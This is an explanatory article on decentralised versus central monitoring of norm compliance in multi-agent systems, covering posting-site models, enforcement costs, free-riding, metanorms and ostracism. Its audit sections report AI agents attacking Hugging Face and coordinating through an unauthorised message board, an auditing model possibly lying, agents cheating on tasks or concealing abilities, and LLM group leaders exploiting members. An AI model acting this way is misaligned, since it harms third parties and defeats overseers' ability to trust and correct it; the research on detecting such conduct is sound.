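# Decentralised monitoring of norm compliance: agents that check one another instead of a central overseer

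## What does it mean for agents to monitor one another?

In decentralised monitoring, the participants in a shared system check one another's actions for rule-breaking and use their own resources to do so. The more familiar arrangement is a central monitor, a separate component that observes every participant. Computer scientists have compared the two mainly in the study of normative multi-agent systems, a field that took shape in the 2000s using concepts from law and mathematics from game theory. The choice between them has become a practical question now that large numbers of AI agents post and advertise on shared sites.

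### Agents, norms and sanctions

An agent is a program or a person that acts in a shared system and chooses its own actions, such as a railway passenger or a program that writes advertising posts for a shoe company. Agents acting in the same environment make up a multi-agent system, which is open if they can join and leave freely. *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) gives Wikipedia as an example. Anyone can start editing it, stop, and come back under another name.

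Punishment is less effective when the punished agent can return under another name. On Moltbook, a discussion site whose posters are AI agents, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. Fortune (2026) reported that over 1.6 million agents had registered by early February 2026, with only about 17,000 human owners. That is more than ninety agents per owner on average, and an owner with that many loses little when the site expels one.

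A norm is a rule about what agents may or must do, which they are able to break. The dissertation *Governing Governance* (2017) uses the rule that passengers must pay for a ticket before they board a train. For AI agents, *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) gives the example "do not post toxic content". A speed limit is a norm because drivers can exceed it, unlike the top speed of the car's engine. A violation is an action that breaks a norm, such as boarding without a valid ticket. It is inadvertent if the passenger misread the date on the ticket, and strategic if the passenger chose not to pay because the fare is high and inspectors are rare.

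A sanction is a penalty imposed after someone detects a violation, such as a fine or expulsion from the train. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) also counts rewards for compliance as sanctions, but the work on monitoring mostly uses the term for penalties.

### Barriers and ticket inspectors

Norms can be upheld by regimentation, which makes violations impossible, or by enforcement, which leaves them possible but responds to them. A railway uses regimentation when it builds a barrier that opens only for a ticket, and enforcement when it leaves the platform open and sends inspectors to fine anyone without one. Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum (2007), in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, compare a chess program with a game at a real board. The program doesn't let a player move a rook diagonally. At a real board a player can make that move,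 and a referee has to notice it and order the piece back.

Designers cannot rely on barriers alone to prevent violations. *Governing Governance* gives two reasons: some constraints are impossible to build, and some norms should give way in exceptional circumstances, as when a driver has to break the speed limit in an emergency. Grossi and colleagues add that barriers can burden everyone involved. A postal service could rule out damaged deliveries by making the courier wait while the addressee opens each parcel and confirms the contents, but deliveries would become slow and tiresome for both. Rules about content can also require monitoring to enforce. A website can automatically refuse posts above a certain length, but to refuse defamatory ones, a person or program has to read and judge each post.

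Enforcement involves checking for violations and reacting to them. Grossi and colleagues illustrate this with a case modelled on organ allocation in Spain. The norm forbids the national transplant organisation to use racial data in allocating organs. Further rules require an inspecting authority to make random checks every two months and prescribe a fine if the data was used. Either checking or reacting can fail on its own, as when police are not at the roadside to detect speeding, or are there but let the driver go. Agents can also start a check by reporting a violation, which the institution then verifies. Grossi and colleagues set this option aside as more complicated because it requires something like a tribunal.

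Strictly speaking, monitoring covers only the detection of violations, not the response to them. Alechina and colleagues explicitly leave out what should happen to the violator in their paper on Wikipedia. Criado and Such (2015), in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, also study detection and assume that a sanction follows. Studying detection separately is reasonable because a violation must be noticed before it can be sanctioned, and noticing violations is expensive. Criado and Such give the example of speed cameras, which cost so much to install and run that traffic authorities usually put up only a few, at critical spots. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion among language-model agents in model markets, describes detection in open systems as a persistent technical bottleneck.

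Merging the two jobs has its own danger. Ye and Steinhardt begin their experiments with a mechanism in which any report of a violation removes the accused agent at once, without anyone checking whether the report is true.

### The posting example

Alechina, Halpern and colleagues introduced the example on which much of the theory rests in *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016), and the same four researchers developed it more fully in *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2018). In the example, agents want to post content on the web. Norms forbid copyrighted images and abusive or defamatory comments, but agents occasionally submit posts that break them. If such a post appears, it harms the system, which may be fined or sued. The system here is a party with its own interests, separate from those of the agents who use it,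 like the company behind a website.

In each round of the game, a randomly chosen agent submits a post, and another agent may check it before it appears. If the checker finds a violation, the post is discarded and does no harm. If the post is clean, or if nobody checks it, it goes up. The poster gains 1 when an ordinary post goes up and nothing when it does not. The checker loses α, a number between 0 and 1 that represents the effort of checking, whether or not it finds a violation. Everyone else gets 0 for that round. If α is 0.1, the benefit of one post equals the effort of ten checks.

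Discarding a post that violates a norm prevents the violation from taking effect, much as a ticket barrier does. Unlike a barrier, which is always in place, this protection works only if some agent makes the effort to check.

The example depends on each post carrying a digital signature that everyone can trust. The signature identifies the agent and counts as that agent's statement that the content obeys the norm. Signatures make posts traceable but do not enforce the norms. Alechina and colleagues consider it good design to keep tracing separate from the norms, so that different systems can share the same infrastructure. Real sites do not always provide this infrastructure. Fortune reported that Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz obtained credentials that would have let anyone with the technical skill pose as any agent on Moltbook, and that Nagli could also edit existing posts. Until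 Nagli helped the site close these holes, a checker who found a bad post there could not have been sure which agent had written it.

The example also assumes that finding a violation takes work, but that once a checker has found one, anyone can confirm it in negligible time. Tracing a photograph to an earlier publication might take an hour, but comparing the two pictures takes a second. Such evidence settles whether a post was bad, so checkers cannot earn rewards by inventing violations. The assumption suits copied images better than defamation, where a court may need months to decide whether a statement was true. Alechina and colleagues drop it for Wikipedia, where editors can honestly disagree about borderline cases and a committee has to vote.

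The model also makes some smaller simplifications that matter. It assumes that a check never misses a violation, although Alechina and colleagues say they could easily allow for a checker who catches only some. It also assumes that every agent can check every other, which would not hold on a site where judging a post takes expert knowledge. Its norms forbid single actions, so it does not cover a rule about the order of steps in a long procedure.

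### Who does the checking, and who pays

Monitoring on a railway would be decentralised if passengers checked one another's tickets without the railway paying for it. Moving inspectors from one head office onto every train spreads the monitoring over many places, but the railway still employs the inspectors.

Like the railway, software designers have often distributed monitoring while keeping the system responsible for it. In one older design every agent has its own "governor", a program that filters all its messages, and in another a telecommunications company pays some agents to watch the rest. Alechina and colleagues grant that such designs are distributed, but responsibility for monitoring stays with what they call the normative organisation, the component in charge of enforcing norms, and the system bears the cost. Whether agents monitor one another therefore depends on who does the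 checking and who bears its cost, not on the number of monitors or machines they run on. Governors are part of the system, which also bears their cost. The paid watchers are agents, but the telecommunications company still pays for the monitoring.

Other researchers classify monitoring slightly differently. Criado and Such sort systems by whether the agents or the infrastructure does the monitoring, and they count distributed institutional monitors as infrastructure. They also note a drawback of monitoring by agents: whoever programs each agent must build the monitoring into it. Yan and colleagues describe a social approach to enforcement, in which some agents, such as police agents, supervise others. A police force run by the system itself would fit that description, but its monitoring would not be decentralised.

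When agents monitor one another, a designer can no longer assume that the monitors will do what the rules require. Grossi and colleagues assumed that the designer of an electronic institution also programs its referees, so the referees do exactly what the rules require. They added in a footnote that this assumption might not hold if institutions one day hired outside agents as enforcers. Decentralised monitoring weakens the assumption at least as much, because each checker has its own interests and will look at a post only if looking is worth the effort. Predicting what a whole population of such agents will do requires some game theory.

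### Equilibrium and the value of later gains

A strategy is a plan of what an agent will do in each situation, for example "post only clean content and never check". An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent gains by changing its strategy alone. A system can have several equilibria, as with driving, where everyone keeping left is one and everyone keeping right is another. An equilibrium can also be worse for everyone than some alternative. When the whole audience at a concert is standing, everyone might prefer that everyone sat, but a person who sits down alone sees nothing. Because the definition covers only agents who change strategy alone, a coalition, which is a group of agents that coordinate their behaviour for joint gain, may still do better by changing strategies together.

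The theorems about posting use a slightly looser notion, the ε-equilibrium, in which an agent that departs alone can gain at most ε. The theorems allow ε to be as small as one likes. If ε is 0.01, an agent that departs alone can improve its total over the whole game by at most a hundredth of the value of one post, and finding that improvement may well take more effort than it is worth.

The total needs a word of explanation, because the game has no last round and the gains could add up for ever. Alechina and colleagues follow the usual practice of discounting, which rests on the idea that a gain now is worth more than the same gain tomorrow. A gain that arrives one unit of time later counts for only δ times its value, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. Rounds are 1/n of a time unit apart, where n is the number of agents, so each agent gets to post about once per unit however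 large the system is. If u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on are what an agent gets in successive rounds, its total is

u₀ + δ^(1/n) · u₁ + δ^(2/n) · u₂ + …

A patient agent is one whose δ is close to 1. Patience matters a good deal for monitoring because a check takes effort now, while any benefit comes later. Suppose a check takes effort valued at 0.1 and is certain to earn the checker one extra post, worth 1, at some future time. The check is worthwhile if the post comes within about 229 time units when δ is 0.99, or within about three when δ is 0.5.

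Alechina and colleagues reward checkers with tokens, an internal currency that can only be spent on using the system. Their papers share most of the following symbols.

| Symbol | Meaning in the posting example |
|---|---|
| n | number of agents |
| b | chance that a post is bad, when violations are inadvertent |
| α | cost to the checker of one check |
| δ | discount factor; the closer to 1, the more patient the agent |
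| ε | the most an agent can gain by departing alone from an ε-equilibrium |
| κ | what a poster gains from a deliberately bad post that goes up; greater than the 1 that a good post brings |
| β* | rate of bad posts that the designer will tolerate, when violations are strategic |
| k | token threshold: an agent volunteers to check only while it holds fewer than k tokens |
| C | harm to the system from each violation |
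| μ | chance that a checker misjudges a post, in either direction |
| m | number of agents on a committee that votes on a post |

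## What does a central monitor cost, and what does peer checking save?

A central monitor has to observe the agents before it can judge them, so the resources it needs depend heavily on how much it observes. The older designs differ mainly in how much they observe.

### Governors, controllers and cameras

The most thorough approach puts the system's own software between the agents. *AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) describes an infrastructure for markets and similar institutions in which every message goes through the sender's governor, which is part of that software. The designer writes the rules as a diagram of the stages of a conversation, with arrows for the messages that may come next, and the infrastructure blocks any message that has no arrow from the current stage. In the paper's auction example, the designer can add the condition that buyers may accept only the lowest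 offer of the round, so a message accepting a higher offer has no effect. Regimentation of this kind requires the system to examine every message, including those that break no rule.

In *A Peer-to-Peer Normative System to Achieve Social Order*, Grizard, Vercouter and colleagues (2007) proposed a system that lets messages through but monitors them, for networks in which users' computers exchange files without a central server. Each user's agent has a controller agent, which checks the messages that the user's agent sends and receives against the rules. A controller that detects a violation lowers the offender's reputation and can tell other controllers and agents, which may then refuse to deal with the offender. Grizard and colleagues chose reputation as the sanction because nobody in such a network can force a program on someone else's machine to pay a fine.

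A trusted third party supplies one controller per agent, so a network of 10,000 agents would need 10,000 controllers. The peers do not check one another, despite the paper's title. Grizard and colleagues assume that the controllers are trustworthy. They suggest internet providers as possible hosts, in which case the providers would pay the running costs.

Modgil and colleagues (2009) divided monitoring between two layers. As Alechina and colleagues describe the design, trusted observers report on the states of affairs that the norms refer to, and separate monitor agents decide whether a report amounts to a violation. On a railway, an observer would report that a passenger had boarded, and a monitor agent would check for a ticket. The observers can be simple because only the monitor agents need to understand the norms.

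A monitor can also infer some of the actions it did not observe. Criado and Such give the example of three robots that serve six offices, under a norm that forbids a robot to enter an office while another robot occupies it. Cameras cover only some of the corridors. First, robot 1 leaves office A past a camera, while robots 2 and 3 enter A along corridors without one. Then a camera records robot 3 leaving A. A monitor that relies on the recordings alone finds no violation. A monitor that reconstructs the missing actions can find one, because robot 3 started in office E and so must have moved to A, which robot 1 occupied when that move began. Criado and Such found that reconstruction noticeably increased the number of violations their monitor detected. It replaces some cameras with computation, and to reduce that computation they developed an approximate search for the missing actions as well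 as an exhaustive one.

### Two attempts to price enforcement

Balke, De Vos and Padget (2013), in *Evaluating the Cost of Enforcement by Agent-based Simulation*, studied what happens when a telecommunications company pays some of its customers to watch the rest. In a wireless grid, nearby users who want the same file each download one part over the mobile network, then swap parts over a short-range connection that uses about 4% as much energy per bit. A selfish user takes the others' parts and saves battery by not sending their own. To discourage this, the company gives some customers free phone service in return for acting as enforcement agents. These agents join groups like any other user, always send their part, and report partners who do not. The company punishes offenders by sending them messages that drain their batteries.

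Balke and colleagues simulated 400 ordinary users and added enforcement agents equal to 0% to 5% of that number. They set the fine at one to ten times what an offender gained and ran each combination 50 times. They measured the battery power that everyone used, divided by what they would have used if each had downloaded every file alone. This included the enforcement agents' consumption but not the fines.

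Without enforcement the ratio was about 0.78. Enforcement agents lowered it at every level of fine, and it kept falling as their share rose from 1% to 3%, but it went up again at 4% and 5%. Balke and colleagues offer two explanations for the rise. Several enforcement agents may observe the same offence, which the company can punish only once, and successful deterrence leaves additional agents with little to find while they still use power. Deterrence is probably more important, because the researchers also report that two enforcement agents very rarely observed the same exchange.

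In the simulation, 3% means 12 enforcement agents. For a company with T-Mobile's 35.4 million customers in 2011, it would mean giving more than a million people free contracts. At an average revenue of €15 per customer per month, the company would lose about €15.9 million a month. Balke and colleagues consider this rather expensive and suggest hiring fewer agents or rewarding them less. Their optimum of 3% accounts only for battery power, so including the lost revenue would lower it. They also assume that enforcement agents report honestly. The few false accusations, against about 7 users in 100,000, arose when honest users moved out of range before their part arrived.

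Fines might cover the cost of a central monitor. Fagundes, Ossowski and Meneguzzi tested this idea in 2014 with a traffic simulation, in *Analyzing the tradeoff between efficiency and cost of norm enforcement*. Ten selfish agents at a time travel through lanes that each have a compulsory direction. They know the probability that the authority will detect a violation, but not whether it will detect a particular one. The authority collects the fines. It pays a fixed amount for each sanction, and a monitoring cost that grows exponentially with the probability of detection.

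In runs of a million time steps per setting, the authority made a profit when the detection probability was about 0.09 or lower, and its profit was largest at 0.03. This probability applies to each time step, so at 0.03 an agent that travels ten steps in the wrong direction has about a 26% chance of being detected. Fagundes and colleagues warn that such weak enforcement may leave so many conflicts between agents that the norms no longer coordinate traffic.

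An authority funded by fines needs violations, because if every agent obeyed, it would have no income to pay for the monitoring that keeps them obedient. Fagundes and colleagues note that a larger population would bring in more fines and could make some unprofitable systems profitable. That holds only if the cost of detection does not grow with the population, and in their cost formula it does. Agents in an open system can also leave before paying their fines.

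### When a check is worth the effort

Even monitoring that uses few resources can reduce welfare by more than the harm it prevents. For the posting example, Alechina and colleagues compare total welfare per round with and without checks, counting the gains and losses of both the agents and the system. They assume violations are inadvertent, so a post is bad with probability b whatever anyone does.

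Without checks, every post goes up and the poster gains 1. The system suffers harm C with probability b, so expected welfare is 1 − bC. With checks, bad posts never appear, so the poster gains 1 only with probability 1 − b. The checker loses α, and the system suffers no harm. Expected welfare is then 1 − b − α. Checking is worthwhile when

1 − b − α > 1 − bC, or equivalently C > (b + α)/b.

With b = 0.2 and α = 0.1, the limit is 1.5. If each bad post causes harm of 2, welfare is 0.6 without checks and 0.7 with them. If the harm is only 1, welfare is 0.8 without checks and still 0.7 with them, so the site is better off tolerating the bad posts.

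The limit can also be written as 1 + α/b. The 1 is the benefit the poster loses when a checker discards the post, and α/b is the average effort of finding one violation. When one post in five is bad, finding one takes five checks on average, a total effort of 0.5. A violation has to do more harm than the sum of these two amounts. When violations are rare, most of this sum is search effort. If one post in fifty is bad, the limit rises to 6, and if one in five hundred is bad, it rises to 51.

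Checking a random sample of posts does not improve this bargain. If checkers examine a share q of the posts, expected welfare is

(1 − q)(1 − bC) + q(1 − b − α),

which changes in a straight line as q goes from 0 to 1. The best choice is therefore to check everything or nothing, except exactly at the limit, where it makes no difference. This is unlike the wireless grid, where each additional enforcement agent achieved less than the one before. Users there changed their behaviour to avoid fines, whereas an agent that breaks a norm by mistake makes the same number of mistakes however often others check its posts.

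### Who gains when users do the checking

The formula includes the cost of a check but not who does the checking. If a user and the system's own monitor need the same effort to examine a post, total welfare is the same whichever of them does it, and peer checking moves the cost from the system to its users.

The values b = 0.2 and α = 0.1 show how large the shift is. If agents check every post, the average agent makes one check per unit of time, since it posts once per unit of time. The gains and losses per agent are then as follows.

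| Arrangement | Average agent | System, per agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 1 | −0.2C | 1 − 0.2C |
| The system's own monitor | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Agents check one another | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

Compared with a central monitor, peer checking saves the system 0.1 per post but reduces the average agent's benefit from the site by one-eighth. The saving may still determine whether any monitoring happens, because checking every post can take more resources than the system has. How the burden is divided between the system and its users matters less on a website that a community runs for itself. Alechina and colleagues point out that the users of such a site can be thought of as sharing the harm from bad posts, so they protect themselves by checking. On a company's site, the users' work protects the company from fines and lawsuits.

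Peer checking also creates work that a central monitor does not need. In the mechanism of Alechina and colleagues, each post triggers a call for volunteers, and someone has to record how many tokens each agent holds. If every agent keeps a full set of accounts, a system of 1,000 agents has to maintain a million balances, compared with 1,000 in a central ledger. Each call also has to reach up to 999 other agents. Alechina and colleagues note that a small group of agents could keep the accounts for everyone, and they consider the overhead low in any case. That judgement is reasonable when a check takes real effort, as tracing a photograph does, but it would be less reasonable if the check were an automatic scan that used about as many resources as the messages needed to arrange it.

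### The price of an audit in 2026

Checking an AI agent can involve far more than looking at one post. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and coordinated the attack through a message board they were not supposed to have. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

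The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. During their visits, OpenAI raised the limit on how much text they could process per minute tenfold. OpenAI also gave METR free API credits, which pay for access to its models, and METR estimates that it used roughly $400,000 worth. That is about $300 per transcript, not counting the time of the three investigators or of the nine OpenAI researchers who answered their questions. The figure is a poor guide to the price of everyday monitoring, because some of the credits were spent on experiments and the message board rather than the transcripts, and a routine check would be less thorough than an investigation of a serious attack. But it shows how expensive it can be to reconstruct one week of agents'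 behaviour from outside.

Even with this budget, the investigators could not read everything, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of reports, with mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice. One agent left out a large amount of data when it prepared a figure. GPT-5.6 Sol had also run about 5% of the agents involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had lied in some of its analysis. A central auditor that relies on AI to read the evidence therefore also has to consider whether that AI is reliable and honest.

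False alarms add to the work of monitoring. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, had several newer models examine transcripts that METR's human reviewers had already labelled. With false alarms allowed on 5% of the innocent transcripts, the best models caught nearly all the agents that cheated on a task and about 80% of those that concealed their abilities. Catching more of the real cases meant accepting more false alarms. Even at 5%, a million innocent transcripts would produce 50,000 false alarms to investigate. Peers using the same models could divide that work among themselves, but they would not reduce the number of alarms.

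### What a centre can do more cheaply

A central monitor needs to be written only once. The infrastructure of Esteva and colleagues can run any institution that a designer specifies in its language, such as an auction. It also handles low-level communication and coordination, so the agents' programmers can concentrate on how their agents make decisions. Criado and Such objected that peer checking requires each agent's programmer to build in the monitoring. On a site with thousands of owners, some will do this badly, and a change to a norm may require thousands of updates instead of one.

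A centre can also spread a large fixed cost over many checks. Suppose a site maintains an index of copyrighted pictures at a cost of 50 per unit of time, and the index reduces the cost of a check from 0.1 to 0.02. With 100 agents, each posting once per unit of time, checks by peers without the index would cost 10 and the centre would cost 52. With 10,000 agents, the peers would cost 1,000 and the centre 250. The centre becomes cheaper above 625 agents, so under these assumptions the users of a large site would be better off paying the operator to do the checking than doing it themselves.

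They would then depend on the operator to treat them fairly. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) models this problem with agents that form groups to share a fixed cost, which could be that of a monitoring system. Each group has a leader who decides for everyone and can enrich itself at the members' expense. Let F be the fixed cost per round and g the size of the group, including the leader. An agent on its own pays F, while a member pays F/g but gives up control of its decisions, which it values at ℓ. Joining is worthwhile if the saving, F − F/g, is at least ℓ. With the values in the paper's simulations, F = 1 and ℓ = 0.6, a group needs at least three agents.

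Group size also has an upper limit, because the leader may be tempted to exploit members. In the simulations, a leader can take 0.4 from a member in each of five rounds before the member has a chance to leave. If the member then leaves for good, the leader's share of the cost rises from F/g to F/(g − 1), an increase of F/(g(g − 1)) in every later round. With a 99% chance that the game continues after each round, exploiting one member for five rounds brings in an expected 1.96. The expected loss from that member's departure is 2.26 in a group of seven but only 1.70 in a group of eight, so the threat of leaving no longer deters exploitation in groups larger than seven. In a group of thirty, the expected loss is 0.11. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out that audits, legal sanctions or members leaving together could keep the leader of a larger group honest.

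They then ran ten simulations, each with 30 agents using the language model GPT-6 Luna. In five of them, a randomly chosen agent began as leader of all the others, and in the other five every agent began on its own. Each simulation had 20 periods of five rounds, and exploited members automatically left their group at the end of a period. In 117 of the 200 periods, at least two groups had between three and seven agents. But group sizes were unstable. Groups grew, in some cases to 14 agents, broke up after their leaders exploited members, and then formed again.

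Sharing the cost produced savings overall, but the leaders kept most of them. When the agents began on their own, leaders took 91.9% of the gains. When they began under a single leader, leaders took 104.4%, so members were collectively worse off than if they had never joined a group. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues gave leaders an explicit option to exploit members and no monitoring to do, so these percentages are not forecasts for real operators.

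The simulations suggest that the calculation behind the limit of seven is too optimistic, because it assumes that nobody replaces a member who leaves. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also gave a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, 1,988 decisions that Luna had faced as leader. Sol began exploiting additional members in 42% of them and Luna in 32%. Where only Sol chose to exploit, it mostly gave the reason that other agents would soon replace those who left. The operator of an open site, where new users can arrive at any time, could often count on such replacements too.

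## Why would an agent bother to check another?

In the posting example, an agent that checks a post loses α and gets nothing in return. On a company's site, the company bears the harm from bad posts, so the other users have no stake in preventing it. Alechina and colleagues point out that it is an equilibrium for nobody to volunteer to check. Every post then goes up, and no agent gains by being the first to check.

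### Leaving it to the others

Users who share the harm have a reason to want checks, but each would still rather someone else did the checking. Suppose 100 agents run a site together and split the harm from bad posts equally. As before, one post in five is bad, each check lowers the checker's payoff by 0.1, and each bad post that goes up causes harm of 2. Each agent posts once per unit of time, and an agent that does its share of the checking also makes one check. The table shows a single agent's payoff per unit of time.

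| | The other 99 check | The other 99 do not check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent checks | 0.700 | 0.504 |
| The agent does not check | 0.796 | 0.600 |

Whatever the others do, the agent is better off by 0.096 if it does not check. It saves an effort of 0.1 and bears only a hundredth of the 0.4 expected harm from the post it fails to check. If all 100 agents reason this way, each gets 0.6 when it could have had 0.7. Economists call this free-riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to provide it.

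The problem is milder in small groups. An agent has a selfish reason to check a post only if its share of the expected harm from leaving the post unchecked, bC/n, is greater than α. With the values above, this is true only in groups of fewer than four agents. In a group of three, each agent's share is about 0.13, so an agent will check a post if it expects nobody else to, though it would prefer one of the other two to do it, because one check per post is enough. In a group of 100, a single bad post would have to cause harm of more than 50 for an agent to check for its own protection.

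### Pretending, accusing and keeping quiet

Paying agents a fixed amount per check would not solve the problem, because a checker can report that a post is clean without looking at it. The checker collects the same pay, saves α, and is right four times out of five. To expose it, someone has to re-check a bad post, which takes many attempts when violations are rare. Paying only for violations found removes the reward for pretending to check, but checkers then earn nothing if everyone complies.

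A checker can also accuse an innocent agent. If two agents advertise shoes on the same site and the site expels one, the other may gain its customers. A single false report would be enough to get a competitor expelled where nobody verifies accusations, as in Ye and Steinhardt's first mechanism, but not in the posting example, where a checker has to supply evidence.

Evidence does not help when a checker finds a violation and keeps quiet, perhaps because the poster is a friend or has the same owner. A report that a post is clean comes with no proof. If the post later turns out to be bad, the checker may have protected the poster or may never have looked. In the basic model these are the only explanations, since a check never misses a violation. Real checkers also make honest mistakes, so a dishonest checker can claim to have made one.

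### Punishing those who fail to punish

One possible remedy is to make enforcement compulsory. Yan and colleagues give an example in a programming language they designed for norms and sanctions. An agent called Alice has three seconds to complete a task. If she fails and there is no emergency, the program creates a fine, and a second agent, Bob, has two seconds to apply it. If Bob does nothing, the program orders his removal from the system.

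No rule in the example specifies which agent must remove Bob. If a third agent had to do it, that agent would need a reason to, and so would whoever had to punish it for failing. Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer (2009), in *A multiagent network for peer norm enforcement*, call this an infinite regression, because a norm that agents ought to enforce norms would itself need enforcing. The chain has to end with something that enforces norms without being threatened, such as the system itself or an agent programmed to enforce them unconditionally.

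The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested in 1986 whether one extra level might be enough in practice. Galan and Izquierdo later rebuilt his two simulations and ran them for far longer in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2005). In the first simulation, 20 agents repeatedly get an opportunity to break a norm. An agent that breaks it gains 3, while each of the other 19 loses 1 and has a chance S of seeing the violation. S is drawn at random between 0 and 1 for each opportunity, and the agent knows it before deciding whether to break the norm. A witness can punish the offender, in which case the witness loses 2 and the offender loses 9.

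Each agent's strategy consists of two numbers, its boldness and its vengefulness. An agent breaks the norm whenever S is lower than its boldness. When it sees another agent break the norm, it punishes the offender with a probability equal to its vengefulness. After every four rounds, a new generation replaces the old one. Agents that score at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies, those that score at least one standard deviation below it leave none, and the rest leave one. Small random mutations introduce new strategies.

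Punishing others lowers a vengeful agent's own score but benefits everybody, so vengeful agents tend to leave fewer copies. Once vengefulness has fallen far enough, bold agents do best and the norm collapses. Axelrod ran the simulation only five times, for 100 generations each. The runs ended in three different ways, but he concluded that collapse was the usual long-run result. Galan and Izquierdo confirmed this with 1,000 runs of up to a million generations.

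In the second simulation Axelrod added a metanorm, a norm about upholding other norms. Agents now have to punish the offenders they see. If a witness fails to punish, each of the 18 remaining agents has the same chance S of noticing and can punish the witness. As with ordinary punishment, the punisher loses 2 points and the punished agent loses 9. A single vengefulness value governs both kinds of punishment. The norm took hold in all five runs, and Axelrod concluded that metanorms can prevent violations if the initial conditions are favourable enough.

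Galan and Izquierdo also found the norm almost always in force after 100 generations, but after a million it had usually collapsed. Some arithmetic for a population in which everyone always punishes shows why. The number of copies an agent leaves depends on how well it does relative to the others. An offender gains 3 while each of the others loses 1, so it gains 4 on them. It then loses an expected 171S to punishment by the 19 others, each of whom loses an expected 2S by punishing, so it falls back by 169S. Breaking the norm therefore puts the offender ahead only when S is below 4/169, or about 2.4%.

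The only violations left are therefore ones that hardly anyone sees. A witness who ignores such a violation saves 2 but risks a penalty of 9 from each of 18 agents, each with probability S. The expected loss is 162S, which is less than 2 when S is below about 1.2%. If boldness drifts slightly lower, most remaining violations fall in this range, and agents that ignore them do better than agents that punish them. Vengefulness then declines, which makes ignoring violations even safer, and eventually bold agents take over.

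Galan and Izquierdo tested this explanation by raising the gain from a violation from 3 to 10. The norm still held in almost all runs. Agents broke it at higher values of S, so others more often noticed when a witness failed to punish, and vengefulness stayed high.

Axelrod's result also depended on severe penalties. In one round, an agent can gain 3 from a single violation but lose as much as 3,078 for failing to punish others. People may grumble at a colleague who is late for a meeting, but they seldom grumble as much at those who did not complain. When Galan and Izquierdo reduced the penalty for failing to punish, and the punisher's own loss from imposing it, to a tenth of their original values, the norm collapsed quickly. They also doubt that the norm could last if agents could be strict with offenders but lenient with those who fail to punish, because agents that obeyed the norm but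 did not enforce it would then have the advantage.

A metanorm would be even harder to sustain on the posting site, where checking a post takes effort and other agents can't see whether an agent checked it or only pretended to. In Axelrod's model, agents see violations without effort, and others can see whether a witness punished the violator.

### Shutting offenders out

Refusing to deal with an offender may be easier to motivate than punishing it, since an agent that refuses also protects itself. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues studied this sanction, known as ostracism, in a network where each agent is linked directly only to its neighbours. To interact with anyone else, an agent needs a chain of intermediaries willing to give it access.

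An agent that knows of a violation can respond in four ways:

- *avoiding*: it refuses to interact with the offender;
- *blocking*: it refuses to give the offender access to its own neighbours;
- *protecting*: it does not offer the offender as a partner to others;
- *informing*: if it was the victim, it reveals the violation to the intermediaries.

The last response could invite false accusations, which Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues prevent with encryption. The intermediaries pass on messages they cannot read. To report a violation, the victim sends them the unencrypted messages. The intermediaries encrypt these again and compare them with what they passed on earlier. An agent therefore cannot invent an interaction, though it can still choose not to report a real one.

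If all agents avoid known offenders, each pair of agents can have at most one interaction that involves a violation, because the victim then refuses to interact with the offender again. With n agents, the total cannot exceed the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2. A network of 100 agents could therefore have at most 4,950 such interactions, however long it ran.

If all agents respond in all four ways, each violation also closes the route by which the offender reached its victim, because the neighbour on that route learns of the violation and will not help the offender again. An offender can then commit at most one violation per neighbour, so the total cannot exceed twice the number of links, or 1,000 in a network of 100 agents and 500 links. An offender with ten neighbours can commit ten violations, compared with 99 if the others merely avoid it. The stricter responses give a lower limit than avoidance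 alone only if agents have, on average, fewer neighbours than about half the population.

These limits hold only if every agent does its part. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues acknowledge that agents may save resources by not applying sanctions, and they leave incentives to future work. They ran 552,960 simulations with 10 to 200 agents to see what happens when only some agents enforce the norm. The share of violators' potential interactions that ended in a violation was 17.8 percentage points lower when half the agents were enforcers than when a tenth were. Protecting lowered this share by 7.4 points on average and blocking by 3.1.

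Informing lowered the rate by only 0.3 points, and in simulations with more rounds than agents it raised it by 0.4. Violators also received the reports, learned from them which agents were enforcers, and looked for victims elsewhere. An agent therefore has a selfish reason to report, because offenders will then leave it alone. But this partly shifts the harm to agents that do not report, so frequent reporting does not guarantee fewer violations overall.

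### What people do at their own expense

People often punish offenders even when they gain nothing from it. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) let participants punish group members who contributed little to a shared project. Punishing was costly and brought the punisher no material benefit, yet participants punished free-riders heavily. They punished a member more heavily the further that member's contribution fell below what the rest of the group gave.

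*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports an experiment of this kind with 1,120 university students in 16 cities. In each round, every member of a group of four received 20 tokens, worth real money, and decided how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member. If all four contributed everything, each earned 32. But members got back only 0.4 of each token they contributed, so they could always earn more by keeping it. A member who kept everything while the other three contributed everything earned 44.

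The groups played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. In the rounds with punishment, members saw what the others had contributed and could then assign each of them up to ten points. Each point cost the punisher one token and the target three, and nobody learned who had punished them.

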